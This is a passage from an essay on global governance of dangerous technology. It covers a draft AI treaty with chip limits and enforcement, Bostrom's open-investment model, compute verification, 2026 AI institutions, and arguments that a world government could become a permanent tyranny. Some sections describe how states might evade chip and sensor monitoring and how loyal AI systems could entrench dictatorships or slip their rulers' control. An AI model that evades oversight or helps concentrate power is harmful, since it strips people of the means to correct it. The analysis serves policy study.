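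This protection would not last if research continued. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that better algorithms cut the computation needed for a given level of ability by two-thirds each year. To give the same assurance, the limit of 16 chips would have to fall to about five after one year, two after two years, and less than one after three. The draft would therefore also ban research that would make general-purpose AI much more capable or much cheaper to train, and restrict research on more efficient AI chips. The drafters dislike restricting research but see no alternative. They estimate that only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the necessary skills, and they would rely on interviews, whistleblowers and intelligence services to check what they were doing.

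A country accused of cheating would have five days to respond. The Council could then demand more monitoring, tell the country to give up chips, or call for sanctions. If everything else failed, members could carry out a limited cyberattack or military strike on a facility, even in a country that had never signed.

Because the Council must be unanimous, the United States and China could each block a ruling against itself. Either could still act on its own evidence, as Henry Wallace said of the Baruch Plan, and the draft explicitly permits this. But a strike on a nuclear power's data center could start a very destructive war. The military clause is therefore a more credible threat against small countries than between the two main members. Their compliance would depend mostly on whether they still wanted the treaty.

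A member could leave with 12 months' notice, during which it would have to help the others make sure it kept no capacity to build superintelligence. A government that had decided to race would have little reason to cooperate. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that such a country might move quickly, because the treaty lets existing chips remain in use. If members had destroyed the chips and closed the factories, rebuilding might take a decade or more.

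The proposal says the political will for such a treaty does not exist yet and suggests starting with smaller steps, such as secure communication between American and Chinese officials and advance notice of major training runs.

The draft may also be out of date, because it concentrates on training and mostly leaves people free to run existing models. The drafters warn that this would no longer be enough once AI could do a substantial part of AI research. *UK Warns AI Is Outpacing Human Oversight* (Faisal, 2026) reported that OpenAI valued its research agents' work in September 2026 at roughly twice what it paid its researchers, not counting shares. A treaty written now would probably also have to control how companies use their best models, which would require closer monitoring.

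### Open global investment

Bostrom's own proposal for AI would require much less of governments. *Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI* (Bostrom, 2025) proposes that one or more companies build AGI under national regulation, with people and governments worldwide able to buy shares in them. Even rival governments could invest, with each country's stake perhaps capped at 20 percent.

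Shareholders would gain from the leading AI company's success, so a rival government that owned part of the company would have less reason to race against it or sabotage it. Rich and powerful shareholders would also have a reason to oppose any attempt by the host government, probably the United States, to seize the company. The host government would still set safety rules and could stop dangerous work. For further protection, the company could place some data centers abroad, or give a group of countries cryptographic keys that would let, for instance, any two-thirds of them shut down its data centers.

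Bostrom argues that worldwide share ownership would be fairer than a project owned by the American government, which would exclude 95.8 percent of humanity. He compares the two by their Gini coefficients, which measure inequality from 0, when everyone owns the same amount, to 1, when one person owns everything. He estimates 0.90 to 0.92 for worldwide share ownership and 0.96 for a project in which all Americans had equal stakes.

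Equal ownership does not guarantee equal control. In Bostrom's illustration, some shares carry one vote and others carry 1,000. Someone who owned 1 percent of the company in 1,000-vote shares could outvote the owners of the other 99 percent by about ten to one if they all held one-vote shares. Bostrom says that votes should ideally be widely distributed too, but founders have an obvious reason to prefer that they be concentrated.

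The main weakness is that the race would continue. Bostrom concedes that the current opportunities to invest are "certainly not enough" to make America's rivals give up their own projects, though he thinks shares might reduce their urgency. Less urgency would lower *q* in the example at the start of this section, but perhaps not below 0.29. Companies building AGI in the same country would also still compete with one another.

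### Whether Bostrom has changed his view

In 2019 Bostrom argued that reliably surviving a black ball would require much stronger global governance. Six years later he proposed a model that he called "basically the status quo" in a preamble for the forum LessWrong. This looks like a reversal, because the status quo is the semi-anarchic default condition.

Bostrom has not withdrawn his earlier argument, which concerned what a vulnerable world would need. The 2025 paper instead compares arrangements that governments and companies might realistically adopt before AGI arrives. Bostrom still says that people should favour worldwide voluntary cooperation whenever it is possible, and he presents his model as something to prepare in case it is not. He leaves room for additional treaties and does not address whether anyone should build AGI at all. He says in the preamble that he does not have a very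 high level of conviction in the model.

His practical advice seems to have changed. In 2019 he treated the slowness of international agreements as a reason to begin early. In 2025 he expects that an IAEA-style agency could take years or decades to develop, so he favors relying on companies and property law in the meantime. Both positions make sense if it is now too late to begin early. But if the race is as dangerous as he suggested in 2019, open investment would leave much of that danger, and he does not estimate how much it would remove.

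### Checking compliance through chips and data centers

All the designs that restrict rivals depend on knowing what other countries do with their chips. The concentrated supply chain makes this easier. Nvidia designs most AI chips, the Taiwanese company TSMC manufactures them, and TSMC's most advanced machines come from a single Dutch company, ASML. Inspectors could track new chips from the factory, but they would also have to find the chips companies have already bought.

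Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, divide the task into two parts. Inspectors have to confirm that the computing a developer declares is what the developer says it is, and that nobody is doing any large-scale computing in secret. They propose six sources of evidence:

1. Security features inside the chips keep a record of what the chips do.
2. Devices attached to the network intercept the data that passes between chips.
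3. Sensors measure electricity use, and a separate trusted computer repeats some of the work to see whether the results match.
4. Whistleblowers report violations.
5. Inspectors interview employees.
6. Intelligence agencies investigate independently.

Inspectors can expose a false declaration by repeating a fraction of the work. If a developer divides a training run into 1,000 segments and lies about ten of them, inspectors who repeat 100 randomly chosen segments have about a 65 percent chance of including at least one of the ten. Repeating 300 raises the chance to 97 percent. The electricity readings help inspectors judge whether the chips had time for undeclared work.

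Guarding the chips themselves is a more familiar problem. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) rates joint monitoring of a data center's gates as highly feasible within two years. American and Russian inspectors did something similar at missile factories under the START arms control treaty.

Baker and colleagues expect that a determined state could get around the chip features, network devices and sensors until researchers make substantial progress on them. Whistleblowing and interviews could be used sooner, but they work only if someone who knows about a violation is willing to reveal it or unable to hide it.

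Some violations would be hard to detect even with better equipment. A government might hide a data center it filled with chips before tracking began, or spread the work over many small sites. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) points out that financial regulators can watch money as it passes through banks, but a company that runs AI on its own chips uses no such intermediary. A new algorithm would also be hard to detect if it existed only in a few researchers' heads.

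Even perfect monitoring would not show that a permitted model was safe. It could show that a developer had used fewer than 10²⁴ operations, but not whether that limit was low enough. The heads of Britain's AI Security Institute told the prime minister in a November 2026 letter, quoted by Faisal, that there are "no known methods for ensuring" that a model always acts as its developers intend. A treaty can therefore limit the size of a training run much more easily than it can require the resulting model to be safe.

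### What exists in December 2026

No global institution can yet inspect a private data center without permission or stop a training run. In *Architecture Without an Architect?*, Chesterman (2026) describes the international response as "overwhelmingly non-binding". He cites a 2024 UN estimate that only the G7 members had joined all seven of the most important AI initiatives, while about a hundred countries had joined none.

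| Institution or proposal | Origin | Binding powers |
|---|---|---|
| **UN scientific panel on AI** | The General Assembly created it in August 2025 | None; its experts assess evidence |
| **UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance** | The same resolution | None; governments exchange views |
| **Network of national AI safety institutes** | Member governments launched it in November 2024 | None; members compare ways of testing models |
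| **World AI Cooperation Organization** | China proposed it in July 2025 | None in the proposal, which stresses cooperation and access for poorer countries |
| **Manchester Compact** | Britain proposed it in November 2026 | None so far; countries have not agreed a text |

The UN bodies are modest because governments wanted them to be. Chesterman recalls that when governments discussed AI at a UN summit in 2024, there was "no appetite and even less money" for anything ambitious. The scientific panel has 40 members and publishes assessments without prescribing policy. Its assessments may help governments agree on the danger, which the nuclear comparison suggests is important, but they don't give anyone the power to act on it.

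The safety institutes know more about the most advanced models because some companies let them run tests before release. Their work has depended largely on that cooperation. Chesterman notes that Britain and the United States had renamed their institutes by 2025, and that that year's international meeting replaced the theme of safety with "AI Action". The strongest binding rules are regional or national. The European Union's AI Act, for example, allows fines for companies that offer powerful models in Europe without meeting its safety requirements.

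Calls for something stronger increased in late 2026. After world leaders urged restraint at the UN in September, Aguirre (2026), in *Statement*, welcomed their words on behalf of the Future of Life Institute, a campaigning organization, but said practical solutions were needed. In November, UN secretary-general António Guterres asked countries to develop a framework for managing AI risks within a year (Euronews, *UN chief urges nations to establish AI safety safeguards within a year*, 2026).

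The British prime minister, Andy Burnham, followed on 30 November. He said that AI capable of improving itself "has come a lot closer in recent months", according to CNA's *UK's Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026). Britain will lead the G20, a group of major economies, in 2027, and Burnham wants its members to agree a Manchester Compact. The Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026) sets out four aims:

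- AI does what people want, and they can notice and intervene when it goes wrong.
- Developers are open about risks and quickly report incidents.
- Independent experts can check that developers are managing the risks.
- AI serves the public good and stays out of the hands of people who would misuse it.

The AI Security Institute plans to publish proposed standards before the next G20 meeting, in Miami, and Burnham has offered the institute's expertise to other countries. Independent checks would come closest to verification, but the announcement sets no limit on training, gives inspectors no right of entry and specifies no penalty. G20 agreements are also political promises rather than treaties. Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026) reports that the British government will seek international agreement before it introduces dedicated legislation.

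The G20 is still a sensible place to try because both the United States and China belong to it, though their membership will also make agreement difficult. The Greek news site Enikos, relaying a Politico report in *«Συμμαχία των Προθύμων» για το AI* (2026), listed American reservations, Chinese ambitions, pressure from technology companies and a very tight timetable among the obstacles.

### Whether AI itself should govern

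People would run all the institutions described so far. In November 2026, AI industry leaders argued publicly about whether superintelligent AI should ever take over some of that power. Axios reported on 25 November that some employees of Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, believed that humanity would hand decisions to such systems and often should. The article also cited earlier remarks by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, about trusting AI with life-and-death decisions.

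Sam Altman of OpenAI and Alexandr Wang of Meta both defended human control, without mentioning Anthropic. Amodei replied that it was "absurd" to suggest he wanted people to surrender their free will, according to Newsweek, and said AI should remain under democratic control. Anthropic added that it trains Claude not to undermine human oversight. Axios stood by its report. Burnham took the firmest position a few days later, saying that "humans must always retain control over AI systems".

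Altman and his OpenAI colleague Greg Brockman also want AI companies to agree on limits to how intelligent their systems become, with safeguards in place before each increase. Constantin (2026) reported the proposal on 30 November in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*. Companies could reach an agreement faster than governments could conclude a treaty, but each company would still be tempted to exceed the limit while the others kept to it, and would need a way to check that the others were complying.

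None of these leaders publicly argued that AI should rule. They disagreed partly about what counts as handing over power. Amodei distinguished an AI that governs society from one that completes a task, such as driving a car. The distinction is reasonable, but it would be hard to apply to the institutions proposed for AI. A treaty agency might give AI the task of searching millions of computing records for forbidden training runs. But if the inspectors could not follow its reasoning and always accepted its conclusions, the AI would in effect be deciding which countries had broken the treaty.

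## The objection that a world government could become a permanent tyranny

An authority that can stop any state from building a forbidden weapon may also be able to stop anyone from removing it from power. People who oppose world government on these grounds argue that even if it began well, it might become a tyranny at some point, and that with no other countries left, nobody could end the tyranny.

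### Kant and the tyranny argument

The best-known warning comes from Kant's *Perpetual Peace* (1795). Kant argued that a despot keeps the peace "on the graveyard of freedom" by weakening every other power, while free peoples keep it through a balance among vigorously competing powers. He preferred a federation of free states to a single power that had absorbed all the others. He expected laws to lose their force as a government extended its range, producing "a soulless despotism" that would finally collapse into anarchy, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy recounts. He was objecting to a universal monarchy, and he still considered a world republic of free and equal citizens the ideal end of history.

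Kant expected a despotic world government to collapse, not to become a permanent tyranny. He thought it would be weak as well as cruel, presumably because an eighteenth-century ruler could not enforce laws on the far side of the world. A government with satellites, digital records and software to search them might be able to, so its despotism could last.

Two later scholars of international relations, Kenneth Waltz and Martin Wight, added other reasons for distrust. Waltz argued in 1979 that a world government would not deliver impartial justice because, like national governments, it would pursue its own interests as an organization, at the expense of the states beneath it. Resistance could then lead to endless civil wars. Wight observed that ideals of human unity usually turn into tyranny and imperialism in practice. Most historical examples are empires that one people imposed on others,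 so his observation is stronger evidence against a world government created by conquest than against one created by consent.

### How totalitarian regimes ended

*The Totalitarian Threat*, by the economist Bryan Caplan, is the most detailed modern version of this objection. It is a chapter in *Global Catastrophic Risks* (2008), which Bostrom edited with Ćirković more than a decade before he published the argument for global governance that the objection challenges.

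Caplan calls a regime totalitarian if it tries to remake human nature. Such a regime needs an official ideology that excludes all others, a single party under a leader, police terror, and control of the media, the armed forces and the economy. Ordinary authoritarian governments want less from their people and have often lasted a long time. Caplan cites estimates that Maoist China killed about 65 million civilians, Nazi Germany 25 million and the Soviet Union 20 million.

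None of the three stayed totalitarian for very long. Caplan asks whether this was inherent in totalitarianism or an accident, because a future regime could learn to avoid an accident.

Nazi Germany lasted twelve years and ended in military defeat. Caplan thinks Hitler could have remained dictator for life with a less aggressive foreign policy, since he faced no serious opposition at home and his generals wanted more caution. The claim about opposition is a little too strong, because German officers nearly killed him in July 1944, but by then he was losing the war.

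Stalin and Mao both ruled until they died, and their systems softened under their successors. Nikita Khrushchev released most of the Soviet Union's slave labourers and let the public learn about some of Stalin's crimes, which demoralized loyal Communists. His colleagues replaced him with hardliners, but they grew old, and in 1985 the party leadership chose the 54-year-old Mikhail Gorbachev. He lost control of his moderate reforms, and the Soviet Union broke up in 1991. China changed faster. Mao died in 1976, and after a short power struggle Deng Xiaoping took over, effectively returned farming to private hands, and reduced the role of ideology in daily life.

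Caplan argues that these systems changed because new leaders were unwilling to keep sacrificing lives and wealth. He rejects the common view that the systems changed because they no longer worked. They were most secure when they performed worst, while Stalin and Mao were starving millions of people to death, and reform came when conditions were comparatively good.

The regimes were therefore vulnerable when power passed to new leaders. Caplan thinks these leaders had lost their belief largely because they could compare their own countries with richer and freer ones, which senior officials were especially likely to visit. As long as freer countries exist, a totalitarian regime can prevent this only by cutting itself off, as Albania did under communism. But it then stops learning from other countries and falls behind, perhaps so far that they can overthrow it at little risk to themselves.

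North Korea doesn't fit the second half of this dilemma very well. Its rulers have twice passed power from father to son while the country fell far behind South Korea, and its nuclear weapons now make it dangerous to attack. This makes Caplan's worry more serious, because it suggests that such a regime can last for generations even beside a free and much richer neighbour. The evidence is thin either way, since Caplan counts the whole collapse of the Soviet bloc as roughly one observation.

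### What a world government would remove

A totalitarian world government would escape the dilemma. There would be no better-run country for its officials to visit and no rival to fall behind if it stagnated. Stagnation might even help it because, as Caplan remarks, "Avoid all change" is an easier rule to follow than avoiding only the changes that endanger the regime.

A few large totalitarian states could produce nearly the same result, as in George Orwell's novel *1984*, where three of them divide the world. Each would only have to keep up with other stagnant societies. The main danger to such an order would be secession, because a country that broke away might become free and make the rest look bad by comparison.

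The replies in the last column of the table below are mostly not Caplan's own.

| What ended or softened past regimes | Under a totalitarian world government | Reply |
|---|---|---|
| **Defeat by another country** | Impossible | A region could still rebel, and might win |
| **Comparison with freer countries** | Impossible | People would remember or read about earlier freedom, and some provinces would still be better run than others |
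| **Fear of falling behind rivals** | Gone | A stagnant regime may handle natural disasters badly |
| **A new leader who does not believe** | Still possible, though less likely | The regime would need new technology to rule this out |

If a democratic world government became totalitarian, memories of a freer society would at first be a considerable obstacle to making the tyranny permanent. For several decades, everyone qualified to lead the government would have grown up in that freer society. A regime that survived its first two or three successions would be much harder to end.

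A world government would also have no foreign enemies. Orwell thought such enemies helped sustain fervor in totalitarian states, an idea Caplan finds interesting. If Orwell was right, a world government would lack one source of support, though its rulers could invent enemies at home, as Stalin did.

### Technologies that could solve the problem of succession

Suppose a regime changes leaders every 20 years. It will have 50 successions in 1,000 years. To have an even chance of surviving them all, it needs a probability *s* of getting through each one such that

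*s*⁵⁰ = 0.5

which gives *s* ≈ 98.6 percent. Stalin's system and Mao's both changed course at the first succession, so this is a very demanding standard.

Caplan describes several technologies that could help a regime meet it:

- Brain scans might reveal secret sceptics before they reached high office.
- New psychiatric drugs might make people docile without making them much less productive.
- Genetic tests might exclude people with a tendency toward independent thinking, since political views are partly heritable. A more ambitious regime could breed loyal citizens.
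- Life extension might keep the same leader in power indefinitely.

Life extension would reduce the number of successions a regime had to survive. If each leader ruled for 200 years, there would be only five successions in 1,000 years, and the regime would need about an 87 percent chance of surviving each one to have an even chance of surviving them all.

A loyalty test would not have to be very accurate either. If ten of 1,000 candidates for office were secret sceptics, a test that caught 90 percent of sceptics but wrongly flagged 10 percent of loyal candidates would flag nine sceptics and 99 loyal people. No fair employer could use such a test, but a regime that rejected all 108 would have 892 candidates left, including only one sceptic, which would cut the share of sceptics from 1 percent to about 0.1 percent. The test could still fail, because a leader may begin to doubt only after taking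 power.

Although Caplan fears world government, he expects better surveillance to make dissent easier to find but not to make totalitarianism last longer. After Stalin, jailing a few thousand dissidents a year was enough to keep the Soviet Union in fear, and cameras would not have exposed the doubts of the people at the top. If he is right, the surveillance in Bostrom's High-tech Panopticon would not by itself make a tyranny last longer. His view probably holds for cameras that record only what people do, but software that could infer what officials believe from everything they say and write would come closer to Caplan's brain scans.

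He also concedes that past technology often helped opponents of tyranny. Photocopiers and fax machines let people behind the Iron Curtain learn about the outside world and organize resistance.

### Caplan's estimates

Caplan gives a probability that a world totalitarian government will emerge within the next 1,000 years and then last for at least 1,000 more.

| Condition | Probability |
|---|---|
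| None: his overall estimate | 5% |
| Genetic screening for personality becomes cheap and accurate, and parents stay free to make their own decisions | 3% |
| The same screening exists, with extensive government regulation | 10% |
| The number of independent countries does not decrease in the next 1,000 years | 0.1% |
| The number of countries falls to one | 25% |

These figures are one economist's judgement. Caplan attributes them to "complexity and guesswork" and offers them mainly to help people see where they disagree. In a 2008 Econlib post, he wrote that he had never lost a night's sleep over the danger, and that anyone the chapter made afraid for their own future was taking him too seriously.

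The number of countries matters most in his argument. By his estimates, moving from many countries to one multiplies the risk by 250, whereas government policy on genetic screening changes it by a factor of about three.

Caplan's estimates don't fit well with the rest of his chapter. If a single world state carries a 25 percent risk, an overall risk of 5 percent implies that the chance of such a state is at most 20 percent. But Caplan also writes that world government seems likely to emerge gradually over a few centuries. If "likely" means more than half, his overall estimate should be more than 12.5 percent. Either he expects most world governments to leave some countries independent, or one of the numbers is wrong.

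*Risks of stable totalitarianism*, a profile by the career-advice organization 80,000 Hours, puts the risk of perpetual totalitarianism much lower than Caplan's 5 percent because most long-lasting totalitarian regimes would eventually end. The disagreement is smaller than it looks, since Caplan's estimate was for a regime that lasts at least 1,000 years, which is a much easier condition to meet than lasting forever.

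### No way out

In an essay for the Cato Institute, the legal scholar Ilya Somin adds that nobody could leave a world state. Emigration has saved millions of people from bad governments. Somin calls it voting with one's feet and considers it in some ways better than ordinary voting. One ballot almost never decides an election, so most voters have little reason to learn about politics, whereas a person who moves to another country gets a different government.

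Somin supports open borders and free trade and dislikes nationalism, so his objection doesn't depend on attachment to national sovereignty. He concedes that a world government might let people move more freely between its regions. This could be a large benefit, because the right to leave a country is of little use if no other country will accept the emigrant, as many Jews who tried to escape Nazi Germany discovered. But moving to another region would not free anyone from the central government, which could close the internal borders again if it wanted to control its people.

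A democratic world government would let people vote, even though they could not emigrate to escape it. Somin answers that democracies can fail, and that even a small yearly risk becomes large over time. In his example, a world government has a 1 percent chance of becoming a dictatorship each year. The chance that it would become one within a century is then about 63 percent. Somin mistakenly gives 37 percent, which is roughly the chance that it would avoid dictatorship for all 100 years (0.99¹⁰⁰), and so he understates his own case.

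The true yearly risk might be higher or lower than 1 percent. Somin points out that most of the world's people have little or no experience of stable democracy, and compares the world's average level of political development to Germany's in 1933 or Russia's in 1917. But the risk probably falls as a democracy ages. Stuart Armstrong, then a researcher at Bostrom's institute in Oxford, takes an informal look at history in *Singleton*, an essay on the forum LessWrong. He judges that regimes are most likely to get worse just after a violent or dramatic change, and that severe declines become unlikely after the first few generations of leaders.

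Dictatorship is a much broader category than totalitarianism. Somin would put the chance of global totalitarianism in the next century or two at "far less than 50 percent" even if a world government existed. He thinks a much smaller chance would still be worth worrying about because the stakes are so high.

### Why permanence matters

Many countries have become dictatorships and later recovered. Suppose that each year a free country has a 1 percent chance of becoming a dictatorship, and a dictatorship has a 2 percent chance of becoming free. In the long run, a country would spend a third of its time under dictatorship (1 / (1 + 2)).

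If the world had ten countries like this and their fortunes were independent, all ten would be dictatorships at the same time in only about one year out of 59,000. With three large states, all three would be dictatorships in about 4 percent of years. A single world state would be a dictatorship in 33 percent of years, assuming it could recover as easily as a country with free neighbours. If having no free neighbours cut its chance of recovery to 0.1 percent a year, it would spend about 91 percent of its time under dictatorship in the long run. If recovery were impossible, the first dictatorship would be permanent.

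Real countries' fates are not independent, since both tyranny and freedom spread by conquest and example. The calculation still shows that a world government could raise the danger in two ways, by putting everyone under the same regime and by removing the outside pressure that helps countries recover from tyranny.

Armstrong therefore counts a stable world tyranny with mass surveillance as an existential risk, alongside human extinction. Bostrom's *Existential Risks* had defined the term as any threat that could cause the extinction of intelligent life originating on Earth or destroy its potential. The survivors of a disaster at Bostrom's 15 percent threshold could still recover, but people under a tyranny that cannot end, and their descendants, could not.

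The philosopher Toby Ord, quoted by 80,000 Hours, counts a terrible regime as an existential catastrophe if, when it ends, humanity is much more likely to collapse than to recover its prospects. The regime doesn't have to last for millions of years. If those prospects are still open when it ends, he calls it only "a dark age". By this test, even the 1,000-year regime in Caplan's estimate might be a dark age, so his 5 percent is not an estimate of existential risk.

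Armstrong is less certain that a world tyranny would be stable than his definition might suggest. The historical examples he considered gave him the impression that dictatorships are not very stable, which was a revelation to him. A government with total surveillance could stop popular revolutions, so he excludes them as a remedy, but the Soviet Union and China both improved from within.

Armstrong recognizes that those governments had rivals, and proposes studying isolated societies instead. One is Japan under the Tokugawa shoguns, who largely closed the country for more than two centuries. Their rule was authoritarian rather than totalitarian, and it collapsed within fifteen years of the arrival of American warships in 1853. This fits Caplan's theory, since it is another case of an isolated regime lasting until outsiders came. He also points out that there is no good example of a large,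 isolated and recent democracy, which would be most informative about a democratic world government.

### Whether AI would make such regimes last

Caplan wrote before modern AI, which might now do much of what he expected from brain scans and genetic engineering. The governance researcher Allan Dafoe argues that lie detection, social manipulation, autonomous weapons and sensors everywhere could shift power from the public to a few leaders. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) quotes Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, as saying that AI could create "infinitely stable dictatorships".

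The most important change might be that AI could carry out a ruler's orders in place of people. Every past dictator needed soldiers, police and officials, who could refuse to obey. In August 1991, a coup by Soviet hardliners collapsed in three days, partly because troops would not storm the Russian parliament. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) argues that it would be much easier to ensure the permanent loyalty of AI supporters than of human ones. A regime could also use AI to search vast amounts of data for dissenters. With these tools and no competing states, the constitution of a global government might last an extremely long time.

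Software might solve Caplan's problem of succession without extending anyone's life. A human successor has a different mind from the previous ruler, but a regime could copy an AI exactly and check later versions against the original. It could give this AI the power to appoint officials, or to remove any leader who tried to change the system.

However, the technology would have to work. Nobody knows how to ensure that a model always acts as its developers intend, as the heads of Britain's AI Security Institute told the prime minister. A dictator who relied on AI soldiers might therefore lose control of them, which would end the dictatorship but might not help anybody else.

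AI could also concentrate power before any world government existed. *The AI Risk Spectrum* predicts that the present concentration of AI infrastructure in a few companies and states will be "nearly impossible to reverse". That irreversibility is much harder to establish than the concentration itself. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) says that any account of permanent disempowerment has to include why the available means of correction would fail. Loyal AI forces would explain why mutinies fail, but not how a ruler got past courts, elections and rival countries in the first place.

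AI systems already in use provide some evidence about that earlier stage. *From Democracies to Autocracies* (2026) compares AI systems across political regimes and finds that the features that help authoritarian control are common to democracies and autocracies. These features include large combined databases, overreliance on automation, and gaps in oversight. The systems do not have to be especially accurate or advanced. A democratic world government could therefore build many of a future dictator's tools for ordinary administrative reasons. The comparison cannot show how long a dictatorship with such tools would last, since none has had them for more than a few years.

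### Democratic and federal safeguards

Bostrom replied to Caplan in correspondence before the chapter appeared, and Caplan reports the reply in a note. Bostrom suggested that a democratic world government might protect people from a totalitarian one better than the present system does, because under the present system one country could make a breakthrough in AI or nanotechnology and use it to subjugate the rest.

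Caplan answered that modern communications would spread such a breakthrough before its owner could reorganize the world. He therefore expected any world government to begin democratically, and thought the danger would come later. His answer is less convincing now because it assumes that a lead of a few months is too short to matter. Forethought suggests that the first project to build superintelligence might be able to disarm every other military power. If so, keeping many independent states is not a safe default either, because one of them may conquer the others.

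A federal constitution might also help, by leaving most powers with the member states. Somin doubts that such limits would last, noting that the central governments of the United States, Canada and Australia have all gained power over time, especially in crises. But these are also three of the world's longest-lasting democracies, so their history gives little reason to think that a growing central government usually becomes a tyranny.

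Somin's objection applies less strongly to an agency with a single task. If an inspectorate could enter laboratories but had no army or power to tax, member countries would keep their own governments, and people could still emigrate between them. But Somin also warns against strong forms of global governance, since they might grow into a world state without anyone announcing it. An undeclared world government might even attract less opposition than a declared one.

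Bostrom accepts much of this. In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* he warns that a world government would create a "single point of failure", which a harmful ideology or interest group might capture permanently. The essay *on the vulnerable world hypothesis* objects to such systems in general, and argues that even perfect surveillance by well-meaning people would limit free thought and discourage others from being unusual. If so, a world government could lose many of its potential critics before it did anything tyrannical.

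### Whether to build early or wait

Caplan fears that exaggerated predictions of doom will become the excuse for a world government. He observes that totalitarian movements share the belief that a grave danger justifies great sacrifices. That belief has also accompanied temporary measures, such as the sweeping powers over the economy that the British government took in the Second World War and mostly gave up afterwards. But those powers had an obvious end date because the war would end, whereas powers justified by the danger from new inventions would have none because that danger would continue.

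Bostrom's worry about systems built in a panic is instead a reason to start early. A reader of Caplan's blog similarly argued in a comment on Econlib (2005) that a planned constitution with balanced powers would be safer than drifting into an empire of the strongest. Another reader replied that governments already ignore their constitutions.

Whether building early is safer depends on how likely the emergency is. Suppose a carefully built world government has a 0.1 percent chance each year of becoming a tyranny, or about 9.5 percent over a century. Suppose also that if governments wait, a crisis in 50 years may lead them to create a world government hastily, and that this one would have a 1 percent chance each year of becoming a tyranny. If that happens, the risk over the remaining 50 years is about 39.5 percent. Building early is then safer only if the chance of such a crisis is above about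 24 percent. These numbers are invented, and Bostrom doesn't estimate any of them, but they show that his point holds only if a frightened world is likely enough to create a world government anyway.

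## The objection that a global authority would create the dangers it is meant to prevent

A global authority could do more harm than good even if it lasted only a few decades. It would fail as protection if it killed as many people as a black ball would, or made a black ball more likely. The writer Maxwell Tabarrok argues that a state with the powers Bostrom describes would probably fail in this way. He leaves aside how unpleasant life under it would be and considers only whether it would lower the risk of catastrophe.

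### Keeping power comes first

Tabarrok borrows his first argument from AI safety research. Power is useful for nearly any goal, so agents with very different goals have a reason to seek it. A government that was overthrown could no longer prevent disasters, so even leaders who cared only about safety would have to find and crush their opponents. Tabarrok also expects them to scapegoat some groups.

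He guesses that at least 15 percent of the world's people would strongly resent and resist such a government. Bostrom counts the deaths of that same share of the population as civilizational devastation. Killing on this scale has happened within a single country, Cambodia, where the Khmer Rouge killed or starved roughly a fifth of the people in less than four years.

But a government with total surveillance has less need to kill its people to stay in power. As Caplan noted, jailing a few thousand dissidents a year kept the Soviet Union in fear after Stalin. In a note to his paper, Bostrom suggests that AI police could protect rulers who would otherwise kill much of their own population to stay in power, and that automation could make it cheap to give everyone a good standard of living. This would remove one motive for mass killing, though rulers could still kill out of hatred or ideology.

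Tabarrok's point about innovation is more convincing. In feudal Europe, new merchants and industrialists demanded political influence at the expense of the old landholders. A global authority that wanted to avoid losing power in the same way would have a reason to block any invention, even a harmless one, that might create a rival group. If it blocked most invention, it would bring about the permanent stagnation that Bostrom counts as an existential catastrophe.

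### An authority would arm itself

The second argument is that a global authority would build the most dangerous technologies. It would need AI to watch everyone and better weapons than any state that might resist it. Tabarrok expects it to also search for black balls, because destructive inventions would help it stay in control. The weapons would be dangerous even without foreign enemies, since the American Civil War and the Thirty Years War show how deadly wars within a political order can be.

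Bostrom's global institution would not have to keep nuclear weapons, since he also gives the option of dismantling them all. Even a nuclear-armed authority might be an improvement on the present, when nine countries have about 12,000 warheads. A sole owner has no rival's first strike to fear, so the incentive to attack first in Bostrom's "safe first strike" scenario would disappear, though it would return if a rebellion captured half the arsenal.

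The claim about research is harder to dismiss. An authority guarding against engineered viruses might need to study them to recognize cheating, as Baruch's Authority would have studied atomic explosives. Even a well-run laboratory can have an accident. Bostrom concedes in another note that either of his remedies might raise the world's total vulnerability.

Tabarrok also considers it reckless to let an AI system observe all of humanity and summon armed police. In Bostrom's version, a human officer reviews each alert before anyone intervenes. This review is a safeguard if the officers have time to think and are willing to overrule the software.

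### Having the power to solve a problem

In his third argument, Tabarrok responds to Bostrom's remark that effective global governance would make the solution to "safe first strike" trivial. He replies that states already have full power over many harmful activities at home and often subsidize them. Few countries have a national carbon tax, and most spend billions supporting fossil fuels and driving. Farm subsidies encourage emissions, fertilizer runoff and groundwater depletion.

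The usual explanation is that a small group gains a lot from each subsidy while everybody else loses a little. A world state could make this worse. Suppose an industry wants a subsidy of $8 billion a year. In a country of 80 million people, it would cost each person $100, which might be enough to provoke a campaign against it. In a world state of 8 billion people, it would cost each person $1, and hardly anyone would bother to find out about it. Each voter would also have even less influence on a world election than on a national one.

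This is a good argument about slow harms that come from things people like, such as cheap fuel and cheap food, so it applies best to Type-2b vulnerabilities. It is much weaker for weapons, because no large group of voters wants the right to own a nuclear bomb, and governments that subsidize petrol easily forbid private bombs. Dangerous research falls in between, because companies may profit from it and the public may not understand the risk.

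Bostrom partly agrees. He warns that a global institution may be more prone to "bureaucratic sclerosis or political drift away from the public interest" because it is so far from the people it governs.

### Repression and the apocalyptic residual

Surveillance could also enlarge the "apocalyptic residual", the people who want to destroy civilization. Ćirković calls the way totalitarianism adds to this group the Ye Wenjie effect. He fears it could lead to a vicious circle in which stronger policing creates a creeping totalitarianism, which radicalizes more people. Those people would make the world more vulnerable, which would seem to justify still more policing.

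Ćirković's main illustration is the novel from which he took the name, but it is mixed evidence, since Ye Wenjie's chief collaborator is an American billionaire who turned against humanity out of radical environmentalism. Ćirković also cites scholars, including Hannah Arendt, on the destructive drive of totalitarian movements, and quotes the Spanish fascist slogan "Long live death!"

Real cases also give mixed evidence on whether repression produces mass murderers. Egyptian jailers tortured Ayman al-Zawahiri, later the leader of Al-Qaeda, in the early 1980s, but he had become a militant before his arrest. Aum Shinrikyo, which released nerve gas on the Tokyo subway in 1995, developed in a free and peaceful democracy. Repression may well produce some mass murderers, but it isn't necessary, and two cases are too few to show how much it contributes.

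How much this matters depends on how well the surveillance works. If it stops a fraction *e* of attempts and repression multiplies the number of attempts by *m*, the number that succeed changes by a factor of

*m* × (1 − *e*)

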